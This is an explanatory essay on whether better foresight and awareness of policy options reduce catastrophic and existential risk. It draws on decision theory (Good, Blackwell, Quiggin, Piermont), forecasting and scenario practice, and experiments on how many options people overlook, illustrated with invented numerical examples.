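# Can better knowledge of possible futures and policy options reduce catastrophic risk?

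## What it means to know possible futures and policy options

Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that causes death or ruin on a global scale, such as a nuclear war, a severe pandemic or the impact of a large asteroid. Since the mid-twentieth century, governments, companies and scholars have made organised efforts to think about such events in advance. Much of this work is based on the idea that people will suffer fewer catastrophes if they know more about what may happen and what they could do. Critics and defenders of this idea disagree partly because "knowing the future" and "knowing one's options" can each mean several things.

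### Catastrophic and existential risk

Existential risks are the catastrophic risks that would permanently destroy humanity's prospects, but definitions differ on which risks qualify. In the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, Congress limits existential risk to human extinction and uses a broader term, global catastrophic risk, for events that would significantly harm or set back civilization worldwide. The 2022 law that introduced these definitions also ordered a federal assessment of the dangers, which researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, carried out. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) compares the legal definition with that of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently and drastically lose their potential. Toby Ord, another philosopher, gives the example of a totalitarian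 regime that rules the whole world and cannot be escaped. The U.S. definition would not count this as an existential catastrophe, because humanity could survive under such a regime.

In *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh agree with Bostrom that a catastrophe is existential if it rules out recovery. This criterion is harder to apply in an emergency because, as Willis and colleagues note, people may not know in advance whether a collapse will be permanent. A catastrophe can also be gradual. Liu, Lauta and Maas, whose work Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh introduce, describe "boring apocalypses", in which a civilization declines through slow, interconnected failures.

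Catastrophic events are very rare, and some kinds have never happened, so there is little data or experience to learn from. Foresight is an attempt to work around that lack.

### Forecasts, scenarios and options

Foresight is organised thinking about what may happen. One form of it is forecasting, which Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026) describes as making structured, probabilistic predictions about future events. Such a forecast includes a probability, such as a 5% chance that two particular countries will go to war by 2030. Once a forecaster has made enough forecasts, one can check whether the events they gave a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time.

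A scenario is a detailed description of one possible future, which planners use to test their plans without claiming that it will come true. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) explains that planners usually write a small set of contrasting scenarios. The British Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* shows civil servants how to do this with two crossed axes. One runs from a Britain that leads in innovation to a Britain that follows, and the other from a world of closed nations to a world of open ones. The axes produce four possible worlds, and the civil servant asks how a draft policy would fare in each. A research programme that works only while borders stay open would fail in two of them. A strategy is called robust if it does acceptably across many futures,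 even if it is best in none. The OECD's *Strategic Foresight Toolkit for Resilient Public Policy* describes 25 possible disruptions between 2030 and 2050 that can be used in such tests, and warns that they are hypothetical developments, not predictions.

There is some disagreement about how forecasts and scenarios fit together. According to the OECD's *Futures and foresight*, forecasts suit volatile conditions badly because they project the future in a straight line. This is true of extrapolated trends but not of probabilistic forecasts, which can, for example, give a sudden rupture a 10% chance. Whether such probabilities mean anything is harder to settle. According to Tetlock and Scoblic (2021), in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, scenario planners think there are too many possible futures for anyone to judge more than plausibility, while forecasters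 think they can work out the odds. Tetlock and Scoblic want to combine the methods, but several of the forecasting experts who commented on their proposal doubted that this can work under deep uncertainty. The meaning of "foresight" also varies. Scoblic (2021), in *Managing Geopolitical Risks Through Strategic Foresight*, uses it only for imaginative work, as distinct from forecasting, but in its wider sense the word covers both.

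Organised foresight grew out of the Cold War. In the late 1940s Herman Kahn, a young defence analyst at RAND, began telling short stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons, which the magazine strategy+business describes as the seeds of scenario planning. According to Chermack and colleagues, the French government and the US military took up the method in the 1950s, and Royal Dutch Shell brought it into business in the 1970s. The OECD was combining econometric forecasts with more open-ended work on the future from the mid-1970s, although the term "foresight" dates only from the 1980s, according to an account published by the Japan Economic Foundation. Foresight units later spread widely within governments. A study by the School of International Futures (SOIF) of how governments organise foresight covered eight, including Finland, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates,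 and the OECD has run a standing community for public-sector practitioners since 2014. People have worried about human extinction since the nineteenth century, but *Ripples on the great sea of life* (Beard and Torres, 2020) places the emergence of existential risk research as a field in the two decades before it was written. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute dates from 2011 and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk from 2012.

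Knowing what may happen is of little use to someone who can do nothing about it, so the subject also includes policy options. A policy option is a course of action that a government or other body could take, whether or not anyone has thought of it. A decision-maker's option set contains only the options they actually consider, so it is usually much smaller than the full range. For nuclear war, Willis and colleagues list measures including cutting the number of weapons, missile defence, bomb shelters, and stockpiles of food and medicine. An official who has only ever discussed weapons does not have shelters or food in her option set, although her government could provide both. The list may have gaps too, because it contains only the options that Willis and colleagues considered.

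### Three kinds of ignorance

A government may know of a danger without knowing how likely it is. Nuclear war is a familiar danger, yet Willis and colleagues found estimates of its probability this century ranging from negligible to above 80%. By contrast, scientists can use the geological record and telescope observations to estimate that an object about three kilometres across strikes Earth about once in ten million years. In the terms of the economist Frank Knight, whom Scoblic quotes, asteroid strikes are a risk because people know the distribution of outcomes, by calculation or from past experience, and nuclear war is an uncertainty because they do not.

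Theorists distinguish unawareness, which means not having thought of a danger at all, from being unsure about it. The disaster-policy scholar Pielke points out in *Catastrophes of the 21st Century* that in 1960 the world did not yet know that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, threatened the ozone layer. Officials could not have assigned a probability to a danger they had not thought of. Better statistics would not have helped until somebody asked what happened to the gases in the upper atmosphere. Pielke also quotes David Morens, an infectious-disease specialist at the US National Institutes of Health, who in 2015 ranked the disease that nobody can imagine as his greatest worry, followed by the disease that nobody has thought of, and then familiar diseases.

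People may also know about a danger without knowing how to prevent it. Volcanologists know that supereruptions happen and estimate that one occurs roughly every 15,000 years. Willis and colleagues reported highly speculative proposals for preventing one, but no credible option. They also mention untested ideas for softening the effects, such as tents in the stratosphere to contain the erupted material. Without searching, we can't tell whether a remedy doesn't exist or nobody has thought of it yet. Denkenberger and Wade searched for interventions against supervolcanoes, and Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who describe the search, defend it even though many of the interventions are ambitious and untested. A search that finds nothing still doesn't prove that no remedy exists.

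### From knowledge to lower risk

Suppose that somebody does learn something new, whether about a danger or about a remedy. Before it can avert a catastrophe, six things have to go right:

1. Someone finds it.
2. It is right.
3. It reaches those who decide.
4. They have an option that works.
5. They choose that option.
6. Others do not cancel its effect.

The fourth link is missing for supereruptions. The sixth is easy to overlook because it concerns people who aren't involved in the decision. For example, a country that gives up coal does less for the climate if its neighbours then buy that coal cheaply.

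The Johnson Space Center, the part of NASA that runs human spaceflight, is an example of knowledge reaching decision-makers who then rejected it. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study of the case by González and Heracleous. In 2005 a new director asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a hand-picked team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios that took account of the growing commercial space industry and other countries' programmes. At a retreat in 2006 the centre's leaders rejected these scenarios and wrote their own along traditional lines, many of them believing that commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. Private companies have since carried astronauts into orbit, so the team had identified a real possibility. However, the idea of the centre as an "integrator" that links NASA with outside partners survived the retreat and later shaped the centre's alliances.

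Less dramatic failures may be more common. In another study in the same collection, Wade and colleagues read the public reports of 24 large Australian companies and found that most gave little detail on how they had built their climate scenarios or how the scenarios had affected their strategy. Many of these firms did scenario planning for the sake of disclosure, and the results may never have informed a decision.

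When knowledge about the future fails to inform policy, people sometimes disagree about whether the knowledge was bad or someone stopped good knowledge from reaching policymakers. The US National Intelligence Council began publishing *Global Trends*, a report on the coming decades, in the late 1990s. Producing it every four years was the main job of the council's Strategic Futures Group, according to ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies. ODNI's director, Tulsi Gabbard, abolished the group in August 2025. *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (Axios, 2025) quotes her charge that the group had been a hub for "injecting partisan priorities into intelligence projects". Her office said that the draft of the 2025 edition violated professional standards to further a political agenda. *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*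 (Straight Arrow News) reports that former officials gave a different reason, which was that the material on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels.

One weak link matters a great deal, because the chances multiply. Give each of the six links an 80% chance of holding, which sounds respectable, and the chance that they all hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26

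or about 26%. Now suppose that decision-makers choose the working option only 10% of the time, and leave the other links at 80%. The product falls to about 3%. Perfect research, which would make it certain that someone finds the knowledge and that it is right, lifts the figure only to about 5%. Getting decision-makers to choose well 20% of the time lifts it to between 6 and 7%. These numbers are inventions for the sake of the arithmetic, but a good part of the dispute over foresight comes down to which link one believes to be the 10% link.

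Treating the links as independent is a simplification. A government that pays for good foresight probably also listens to it, so its links tend to hold together and the true figure is above 26%. If the links always held or failed together, it would be 80%. Dependence can also lower the figure, since a warning surprising enough to be useful may be the kind that officials disbelieve. Links can also hold partially, as at the Johnson Space Center, where an idea was voted down but later partly accepted. And because the product can't fall below zero, this calculation leaves out the possibility that knowledge does harm.

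### Four positions

People who believe foresight lowers risk think that looking ahead in an organised way will reveal dangers and options early enough to act on them. Slaughter, in *The Role of Futures Studies in Reducing Global Risk*, calls foresight a social necessity in unstable times and argues that a good view of the next twenty years or so gives an organisation strategic options it would otherwise not have. People who hold this view believe we can still get better at finding such knowledge and making it accurate. They also have to assume that the later steps between knowledge and action work well enough for better knowledge to reduce risk. Decision theorists call the gain from better knowledge the value of information, meaning how much a decision is expected to improve if we learn something before making it.

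A second group holds that unseen options are a danger in themselves, because a society can suffer a catastrophe it could have avoided with an option nobody thought of. This group disputes the fourth link. Decision-makers may have excellent forecasts and a firm will to act, and still choose among bad options because a good one isn't among those they are considering.

Others answer that societies mostly know enough already but fail to use what they know. They mainly doubt that decision-makers will act on knowledge, and to a lesser extent that it will reach them. Pielke argues this about hurricanes, earthquakes and other ordinary disasters. Hurricane Katrina in 2005 caused more than 1,000 deaths and $80 billion in losses in a rich country with long experience of such storms and a good idea of how to protect people from them.

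The remaining position is that knowledge can raise the risk, because true information may give somebody the means to do harm. This is called an information hazard. The standard worry is dual-use research, which promises a benefit but could also be used to do harm, such as a study of how a virus spreads. The dispute here is over the last link, where other people can not only cancel the benefit but leave everyone in more danger than before.

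A person can hold several of these views at once. Someone may want a much wider search for remedies and also want biologists to keep certain findings quiet. Pielke's position varies with the danger. He thinks the problem with ordinary disasters is application, but for pandemics and stranger catastrophes he wants more research and a wider discussion, partly so that people can develop options against threats they do not yet imagine. He counted the scientific papers of 2015 and found 18 times as many on climate change as on global pandemics.

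## The case that foresight lowers risk

The case that foresight lowers catastrophic risk can start from a proof that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. He showed that a rational person who decides alone should never expect to lose by looking at free information before choosing. The philosopher Skyrms, who restates the proof in *The Value of Knowledge*, found an earlier version in two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s.

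### Why free information should help

Suppose that someone must choose one act A from a fixed list, and that the outcome also depends on which state of the world K is the true one. She gives each state a probability P(K), and U(A, K) is the utility of the outcome, meaning how good it is for her. If she decides at once, the best she can expect is

max over A of Σ_K P(K) × U(A, K)

In words, she works out the average utility of each act across the possible states and picks the act with the highest average. Now let her see some evidence e first, such as a warning or the absence of one. She revises her probabilities to P(K | e), the probability of each state given that evidence, and then chooses. Before she looks, she can expect

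Σ_e P(e) × [max over A of Σ_K P(K | e) × U(A, K)]

Looking at the evidence before deciding can't lower a person's expected value, because she can choose a different act for each result or still choose the act she would have chosen without looking. Looking raises her expected value if the evidence might change her choice, and is worth nothing to her if she would do the same thing whatever she saw.

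In an invented example, a disaster has a 10% probability and would cost 1,000. The government can take a precaution that costs 150 and removes 80% of the loss. Without a warning, it should wait, because waiting has an expected loss of 100, while taking the precaution has an expected loss of 170 (the 150 it costs plus a 10% chance of losing 200). The precaution becomes worthwhile only when the probability of disaster rises above about 19%.

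Now the government gets a free warning system that sounds before 70% of disasters and gives a false alarm in 10% of the other cases. The probability of disaster rises to about 44% after an alarm, so the government should take the precaution. If there is no alarm, the probability falls to less than 4% and the government should wait.

| Case | Probability | Loss | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
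| Disaster, alarm | 7% | 350 | 24.5 |
| Disaster, no alarm | 3% | 1,000 | 30 |
| No disaster, alarm | 9% | 150 | 13.5 |
| No disaster, no alarm | 81% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 68 |

The warning system reduces the expected loss from 100 to 68, so it is worth 32. If the government acts on only a quarter of the alarms, the system is worth 8. If no precaution exists, it is worth nothing, however accurate it is. It is also worthless if it gives false alarms in more than about a third of the cases without a disaster, because an alarm then no longer raises the probability of disaster above 19%, and a rational government would ignore it.

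Higher stakes don't always make a warning more valuable. Suppose the disaster would cost 10,000 and the same precaution, still priced at 150, would remove 80% of the loss. The government should then take the precaution even if the system gives no warning, because a nearly 4% chance of losing 10,000 is still worth insuring against. The system would never change the decision, so it would be worth nothing. Where people already know a cheap precaution against a terrible event, they should take it, and better forecasts add little. Foresight helps more when precautions are too expensive to take against every danger at once.

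### Which information is better

Good's proof compares having a piece of information with not having it. A government also has to choose between sources of information, and the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source is better than another for every possible decision. His *Comparison of Experiments* used a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which one experiment is more informative than another if a decision-maker with the first can match any risks she could achieve with the second. Blackwell related this to another test, roughly whether one could imitate the second experiment by adding random noise to the results of the first. Other mathematicians proved that the two tests agree for experiments with a finite number of outcomes, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) removed that restriction.

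A garbled forecast therefore can't be more useful to a minister than the original. But for many pairs of sources, neither is better for every decision. A system more sensitive than the one above might sound before 95% of disasters but also give a false alarm in 40% of the other cases. If the precaution costs 150, the sensitive system is worth about 8 and the first system about 32. If the precaution costs 50, the sensitive system is worth about 23 and the first about 18. So a government can't tell which forecasts it needs until it has some idea of what it could do in response.

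### When the theorem applies

Good's theorem is about one person. When several people learn the same thing and react to each other, the information can leave them all worse off. The theorem also assumes that information is free, but foresight units cost money, and a government that waits for a better forecast may act too late for a precaution to work.

Finding something out must not change the situation either. Skyrms gives the example of an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When the time comes to use it, Costello says he is certain it is dry because he lit it earlier to make sure.

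The decision-maker must also be certain that she will draw the right conclusion from the evidence and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The prisoner would do better not to look at the result. Neth shows in *Rational Aversion to Information* that someone who is merely unsure whether she will update correctly can also be rationally required to refuse free and relevant information. Suppose the government in the example would panic at every alarm and spend 600 on a precaution that should cost 150. Its expected loss would then be 140 with the warning system and 100 without it.

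Good's theorem also assumes exact probabilities, which is a particular problem for catastrophic risk. Estimates of the risk of nuclear war, for example, differ so widely that a careful analyst may be willing to give only a range. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not hold for people with such imprecise beliefs, given the plausible existing theories of how they should decide.

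Good's proof treats evidence as a definite fact, but Skyrms shows that the theorem holds for any change of belief, even one that comes from just thinking about a subject, as long as the person trusts the process beforehand. Trusting it means that if she learned now that she would end up giving some event a 30% chance, she would adopt that figure immediately. A scenario workshop can therefore have value even if it produces no new data, provided that the participants have good reason to trust the beliefs they will end up with.

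However, the theorem assumes a fixed list of acts, so it doesn't cover the value of thinking of a new precaution. It also concerns only what the decision-maker expects by her own probabilities, and she may be unlucky or badly mistaken. In the example, the government pays 150 because of a false alarm in 9% of cases, and in those cases it would have been better off without the warning system.

### No second chance

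The theorem applies to everyday decisions as well as catastrophes, but another argument for foresight is specific to catastrophes. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, points out that people learned to deal with car accidents, epidemics and earthquakes through trial and error. Societies see what happens, limit the damage and do better next time. They can't do this with an event that leaves no chance to try again. Bostrom concludes that people must anticipate new threats and act to prevent them before experiencing them, even though such action has economic costs and moral drawbacks.

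Bostrom's first example of a man-made existential risk is the test of the first atomic bomb. Some people worried at the time that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Nobody could safely find out by setting the bomb off, so the only way to settle the question was to think it through beforehand. We now know that this was physically impossible, but he still counts it as a risk because people have to base their decisions on what they know at the time. Toby Ord also argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that trial and error fails for existential risk, and that societies will sometimes have to act before they know whether a danger is real.

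Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh don't think that humanity's long survival with hardly any organised foresight offers much comfort. They describe how the human population may have fallen to between 3,000 and 10,000 about 70,000 years ago, possibly because of a volcanic eruption, although researchers dispute the timing, extent and cause. People recovered from that without planning for it. But human societies are now far more interconnected and have far more powerful technology, so their past survival is no longer a reason to expect that they will continue to survive.

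The argument from trial and error shows that people need foresight, but not that they can have it. Bostrom allows that people can learn about some dangers from smaller versions of them. Small asteroid impacts, for example, help scientists estimate the chance of a large one. But he thinks most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent. He also mentions that people predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union and that it happened anyway. Because everybody benefits from a lower existential risk whether or not they pay for it, he expects that markets may supply too little risk reduction.

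Some catastrophes might happen slowly enough for a warning to be useful. In *Responding to Threats of Climate Change Mega-Catastrophes*, Kousky, Rostapshova and colleagues (2010) consider global and largely irreversible events such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet. The climate might cross a threshold within a few years or decades, while the harm could take much longer to unfold. This would leave time to adapt, although the change may be hard to detect in time. They cite research which found that an earlier and more confident prediction of disruption to ocean currents could be worth orders of magnitude more than the necessary observation system would cost. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, cites an estimate that early information about climate thresholds is worth up to 3% of gross world product. Estimates of the value of information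 normally assume that decision-makers respond well to what they learn, so they correspond to the 32 in the earlier example, not the 8.

### Facts that would reverse a plan

The examples so far have concerned the probability of a known danger, but foresight might also uncover something that shows a whole plan to be mistaken. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, calls this a crucial consideration, meaning one that would overturn our conclusions about where to direct our efforts if we took it into account. He imagines a hiker who is navigating with a map and compass when she notices that the compass magnet has come loose. The needle could be pointing anywhere, so her careful adjustments of direction were useless.

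If there are crucial considerations about catastrophic risk that nobody has found, then people who work hard to reduce the risk may be increasing it. Finding one such consideration could be worth more than many small improvements to the existing plan. The difficulty is that there may be another one behind it. Bostrom illustrates this with the question of whether to fund nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and machines at the scale of molecules:

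1. It could bring better medicine and clean energy, so we should fund it.
2. It could also be used to make new weapons of mass destruction, so we shouldn't.
3. Somebody will develop it anyway, and it would be better if responsible people did so first, so we should.
4. Responsible people are already ahead, and more money would only leave less time to prepare for the dangers, so we shouldn't.
5. Serious preparation will begin only when a large project is under way, and a project that starts earlier will take longer and allow more time for preparation, so we should.
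6. If advanced machine intelligence came first, it might remove the danger from nanotechnology, so we should oppose extra funding.
7. Open opposition would alienate the scientists whose help we need, so we should work with them to make the technology safer.

Bostrom calls such a sequence a deliberation ladder, and he sees no reason to think that this one ends at the seventh step. Someone who stopped at the third step would support extra funding but would no longer do so after the fourth. This weakens the case for foresight somewhat, because a little more analysis may move a person from the right answer to the wrong one. Under Good's theorem, she can still expect some benefit from each further step, but only while thinking uses no resources and the decision can wait.

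Bostrom says he has no crisp answer to this problem. He advises people to avoid hasty actions, especially irrevocable ones, and to invest in finding the considerations still missing. He suggests that when a new argument seems to change everything, people should change their estimates by less than it seems to require, since others like it will probably follow. He also thinks improving civilization's ability to deliberate wisely is fairly safe, although a further crucial consideration could show that even this is a mistake.

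### AI tools for better judgement

AI might make this kind of analysis cheaper and better. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that people are more likely to handle new challenges well if they can see them coming and have good ideas about what to do. Forethought regards rapid progress in AI as the greatest source of existential risk today, but thinks that some AI applications could help manage it. AI forecasting tools could predict new technologies and their strategic consequences. A tool with a strong track record that rival parties trusted could also bring their expectations closer together. Other tools could check facts, or help people with moral and philosophical questions where a subtle mistake might be catastrophic. As AI labour becomes abundant, a system could assess how each new piece of information affects a large body of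 knowledge and flag where a strategy might need rethinking.

Companies will probably build many of these tools anyway. Forethought proposes building the useful ones sooner, for example by collecting training data and devising tests of how well they perform. It accepts that the gain may be only weeks or months for commercially attractive applications, though it could be years for others. It argues that even a short gain can matter while AI is advancing quickly, because a protective technology might then arrive before the dangerous one it is meant to counter. It therefore suggests that perhaps 30% of people who work on existential risk should focus on such applications.

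Forethought warns mainly about tools that help people coordinate, such as automated negotiators and systems for making binding commitments. A small group could use them to gain and keep power, or humanity could commit to choices before it is wise enough to make them. Forethought also considers whether work on useful applications could do harm by speeding up AI in general.

The value of better forecasting tools would still depend on whether people act on the forecasts. In the earlier example, suppose an AI tool raised the share of disasters detected from 70% to 90% and halved the false alarm rate to 5%. If the government heeded every alarm, the system's value would rise from 32 to about 52. If it heeded only a quarter of them, the value would be about 13, less than the 16 it would get from the old system by heeding half.

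### Catastrophes in regulatory analysis

One way to get decision-makers to use foresight is to require it in procedures they already follow. In the United States, federal agencies analyse the costs and benefits of major regulations under guidance from the Office of Management and Budget. The legal scholar Farber examined the 2003 version, which allowed an agency to present several scenarios without probabilities when the science was too uncertain, but didn't explain how to construct or use them. Farber worries that agencies will give little attention to catastrophes because they can't quantify them, even when a catastrophe would matter far more than anything else in the analysis.

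He proposes new guidance modelled on the rules for environmental impact statements, which agencies and courts already know, with specific methods for deciding under deep uncertainty. Some of these methods look for robust strategies. Another, called α-maxmin, asks officials for the best and worst outcomes that are plausible enough to consider, and for a number α between 0 and 1 that represents how pessimistic they want to be. They then score each policy as

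α × (worst outcome) + (1 − α) × (best outcome)

In the earlier example, suppose that nobody knows the probability of the disaster. Waiting leads to a loss of 1,000 at worst and 0 at best, while the precaution leads to a loss of 350 at worst and 150 at best. The precaution scores better if α is above about 0.19, which is also the probability at which it became worthwhile before, because α replaces the probability in the calculation. Officials therefore still have to choose a number. Farber thinks it helps that politicians and the public can understand and debate this number, whereas a technical analysis might hide the same value judgement. He concedes that decision science has no agreed way of handling uncertain catastrophes, but argues that agencies would do better to use imperfect methods than to leave catastrophes out of their decisions.

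## The case that unseen options are a danger in themselves

In the disaster example, the government chose between only two options, waiting and taking a precaution that cost 150. A third option might have been better than either, and people who regard unseen options as a danger in themselves worry about what the government loses by not thinking of it.

### What an overlooked option costs

Suppose that F is the set of all the options available to a decision-maker, and C is her option set, which contains only those she considers. In the same symbols as before, the cost of overlooking the others is

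[max over A in F of Σ_K P(K) × U(A, K)] − [max over A in C of Σ_K P(K) × U(A, K)]

This is the value of the best available option minus the value of the best one she considered. It can't be negative, because every option in C is also in F. It is zero if the best option is in C, even if she has missed many others.

Now someone in the government notices a precaution that costs 50 and works as well as the one that costs 150. Taking it gives an expected loss of 70 (the 50 it costs plus a 10% chance of losing 200), compared with 100 for waiting. Overlooking this precaution had raised the government's expected loss by 30, even though the government had estimated the risk correctly and chosen the better of the two options it knew. It avoids that extra loss without learning anything new about the disaster.

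The discovery also changes what the warning system is worth:

| Best precaution the government knows | Expected loss without warnings | Expected loss with warnings | Value of the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| One that costs 150 | 100 | 68 | 32 |
| One that costs 50 | 70 | 52 | 18 |

The cheaper precaution reduces the value of the warnings from 32 to 18, because the government loses less by acting without them. A government that has thought only of expensive precautions may therefore pay too much for forecasts.

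Options and warnings can also be worth more together than separately. The government gains nothing from having only the warning system or only the precaution that costs 150, but having both saves it 32.

As with information, searching for options takes time and money, and a decision-maker gains only if she recognises the better option when she sees it. But she can't estimate the worth of an option she hasn't thought of, whereas she can estimate what a warning system is worth before she buys it, because she knows which signals it might give.

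### Why an unknown option is not an unlikely one

An official who gives the stratospheric tents a 1% chance of containing a supereruption can roughly estimate their value, fund a test and plan to use them if the test goes well. She can do none of this if she has never thought of the tents, so an unknown option can't be treated as a possibility with a very low probability.

Piermont (2017), in *Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice*, shows that people who are unaware of an option behave differently from people who are unsure about it. In his example, Hal's mother will buy him a new phone in six months, when three models will be on sale. If Hal knows about all three models but not their prices, he can leave her complete instructions for which phone to buy at which prices. If he has never heard of the third model, his instructions can't mention it. If he suspects that there are phones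 he hasn't heard of, he may pay to put off the decision rather than commit to any instructions, however detailed.

Piermont proves that someone who is aware of everything would always accept some such plan. A person who refuses every plan must therefore know that there are things they are unaware of. Someone who is unaware but doesn't suspect it has no reason to wait. Knowing that they may have missed something gives governments a reason to avoid irreversible commitments even when they expect no new data. For example, a government might keep its nuclear waste retrievable in case somebody thinks of a better way to dispose of it. Bostrom likewise advises avoiding irrevocable actions while crucial considerations may be missing.

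Theorists can't simply add unawareness to the usual models of uncertainty. Piermont cites proofs that in the standard framework, a person who is unaware of anything is unaware of everything. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, deal with part of the problem by adding a catch-all outcome that means "none of the above". In their example, each of two medicines may succeed, fail or have an effect that nobody has imagined. A state of the world specifies what each medicine would do, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 states, compared with four without the catch-all. The decision-maker can give the catch-all a probability, and a utility that represents how frightening or exciting she finds the unknown. Discoveries may reduce or increase her sense of how much remains unknown. Mapping the Earth left fewer regions to explore, but discovering the structure of DNA led to new questions.

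A new action changes the decision problem more. If a third medicine appears, each of the nine states splits into three, making 27, because the old descriptions don't specify what the new medicine would do. The decision-maker has to think about how it would perform in every situation she had considered. Karni and Vierø don't model someone who anticipates discovering new actions, and leave that case for future work. Their model therefore helps with unknown side effects, but not with deciding how long to keep looking for a better medicine.

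People who know of a good option may also have a reason to keep quiet about it. In another of Piermont's examples, Hal's mother wants to hire him to write a program. He knows two programming languages, and she knows that in some circumstances a third, Haskell, would be better for both of them. But if she mentions it, Hal may realise how little he knows about programming, decide he could achieve much more on his own project, and turn down the job. She therefore says nothing, and they settle for a worse language.

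Something similar might happen in arms-control talks. One government could know a better method of inspection but fear that proposing it would make the other side wonder what else it had missed and refuse to sign anything. Piermont proves only that such an incentive can exist, not that people often act on it.

### Awareness and information

People can overlook dangers as well as options. The value of awareness is how much a decision can be expected to improve when someone considers possibilities or options they hadn't thought of before. *The value of information and the value of awareness* (Quiggin, 2013) compares the two values for a person who is unaware of some states of the world.

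His simplest case has two equally likely states. To make it concrete, imagine a town that will suffer either a flood or an earthquake. It can get 100 units of protection against one of them if it prepares for nothing else. If nobody in the town has thought of earthquakes, it prepares only for a flood and can expect 50 units. If the town is aware of both dangers but doesn't know which is coming, it should prepare equally for both, and gets m units whichever one happens. If it also knew which was coming, it would get 100. So

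value of awareness = m − 50

value of information = 100 − m

and the two always add up to 50. If preparations for floods and earthquakes have much in common, such as stores of food and medicine, m might be 90. Becoming aware of earthquakes is then worth 40, and a perfect forecast is worth only 10 more. If every unit of protection against one danger means a unit less against the other, m is 50. Awareness is then worth nothing and the forecast is worth 50.

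Quiggin proves that the sum is also constant for more than two states and for a broad class of choices. The published version, Quiggin (2016), adds that the sum doesn't depend on which choices are available, apart from effects of scale.

However, Quiggin's decision-maker knows all her options and is unaware only of some states. The constant sum does not carry over to overlooked options, because a new option can improve the best achievable result. In the disaster example, thinking of the precaution that costs 50 is worth 30, and a perfect forecast is then worth another 45. If the precaution removed the whole loss instead of 80% of it, thinking of it would be worth 50, and the forecast would still be worth 45. Whether the decision-maker overlooks states or options, though, the value of a forecast depends on what she has already thought of.

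Information may even harm someone who is unaware of some events. Galanis (2015), in *The value of information under unawareness*, shows that Good's theorem can fail for such a person, even if she has the right probabilities for the other events and understands her actions and their consequences. This is because whether someone is aware of a thing can itself be evidence, and she treats this evidence asymmetrically.

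As a rough example, suppose people usually hear about a disease only when there is an outbreak nearby. Someone who hears about it can infer that there may be an outbreak. Hearing nothing is a reason to think an outbreak is less likely, but someone who has never thought of the disease can't draw that conclusion.

### How much people overlook

If people usually thought of the best options, overlooking the rest would do little harm. *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) summarises six years of experiments on this and related questions at the University of Oklahoma, funded by the US Office of Naval Research. Several experiments used a real problem, the university's parking shortage. Students acted as representatives to the parking committee and listed every action they could think of, good or bad, with no time limit. The researchers combined the answers into one large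 list and had people rate how useful each action would be.

The typical student wrote down about 11 actions, of which only two or three scored above 45 on a scale where the best action scored 100. The combined list had 25 actions above 45. Only 7% of students thought of the best action, improving campus public transport. Nearly two-thirds thought of a multi-storey car park, which scored 77.5 and was getting a lot of publicity in the student newspaper at the time. A student whose best idea was the car park therefore fell 22.5 points short of the best action.

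Paying people made little difference. In a follow-up, one group could earn up to a dollar for each action depending on its quality, another received 50 cents for every action, and a third received no such payment. The group paid for quantity did somewhat better, but students in this study still found only two or three good actions. When the researchers asked the students how many good actions they had missed, the typical guess was about three, but the true number was more than 20. Gettys compares this problem to high blood pressure, which patients don't notice.

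Experts may not do much better, although the evidence here is about explanations rather than actions. In one study, college advisers learned which courses a student had taken and listed the subjects the student might be specialising in. Their lists had a 51% chance of including the right answer, compared with 48% for lists made by other students. A list of every reasonably plausible answer would have had a 91% chance. In another study, professional mechanics and people who weren't mechanics came up with nearly the same number of explanations for a car's faults.

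*Ability and Expertise in Act Generation* (Engelmann and Gettys, 1983) found one clear exception. It asked 12 graduate students in psychology how their own department could continue to attract talented students. They produced 26 different actions each on average, and the best list was nearly as good as the combined one. To find out whether this was due to their knowledge of the department, Engelmann and Gettys gave them a problem on which they had no special expertise, about a Canadian student who had run out of money and wasn't allowed to take a job. The graduates again did far better than a group of 12 undergraduates, with an average of 8.0 main ideas against 4.9.

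The graduates also scored almost twice as high on a test of thinking up unusual uses for everyday objects. Engelmann and Gettys therefore suspect that a general talent for producing varied ideas explains the result. They consider the effect of expertise unsettled because the groups were so small and included no experts without that talent.

Siebert and Keeney (2015), in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, found a similar gap in important decisions from people's own lives, so the gap isn't limited to laboratory students who may not care much about a parking committee. When the full range of alternatives wasn't obvious, people identified less than half of them. The ones they missed were on average as good as the ones they found. This second finding matters because people could safely miss most of their options if the good ones came to mind first. If quality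 makes no difference to which options people think of, and they find less than half, they miss the best one more than half the time.

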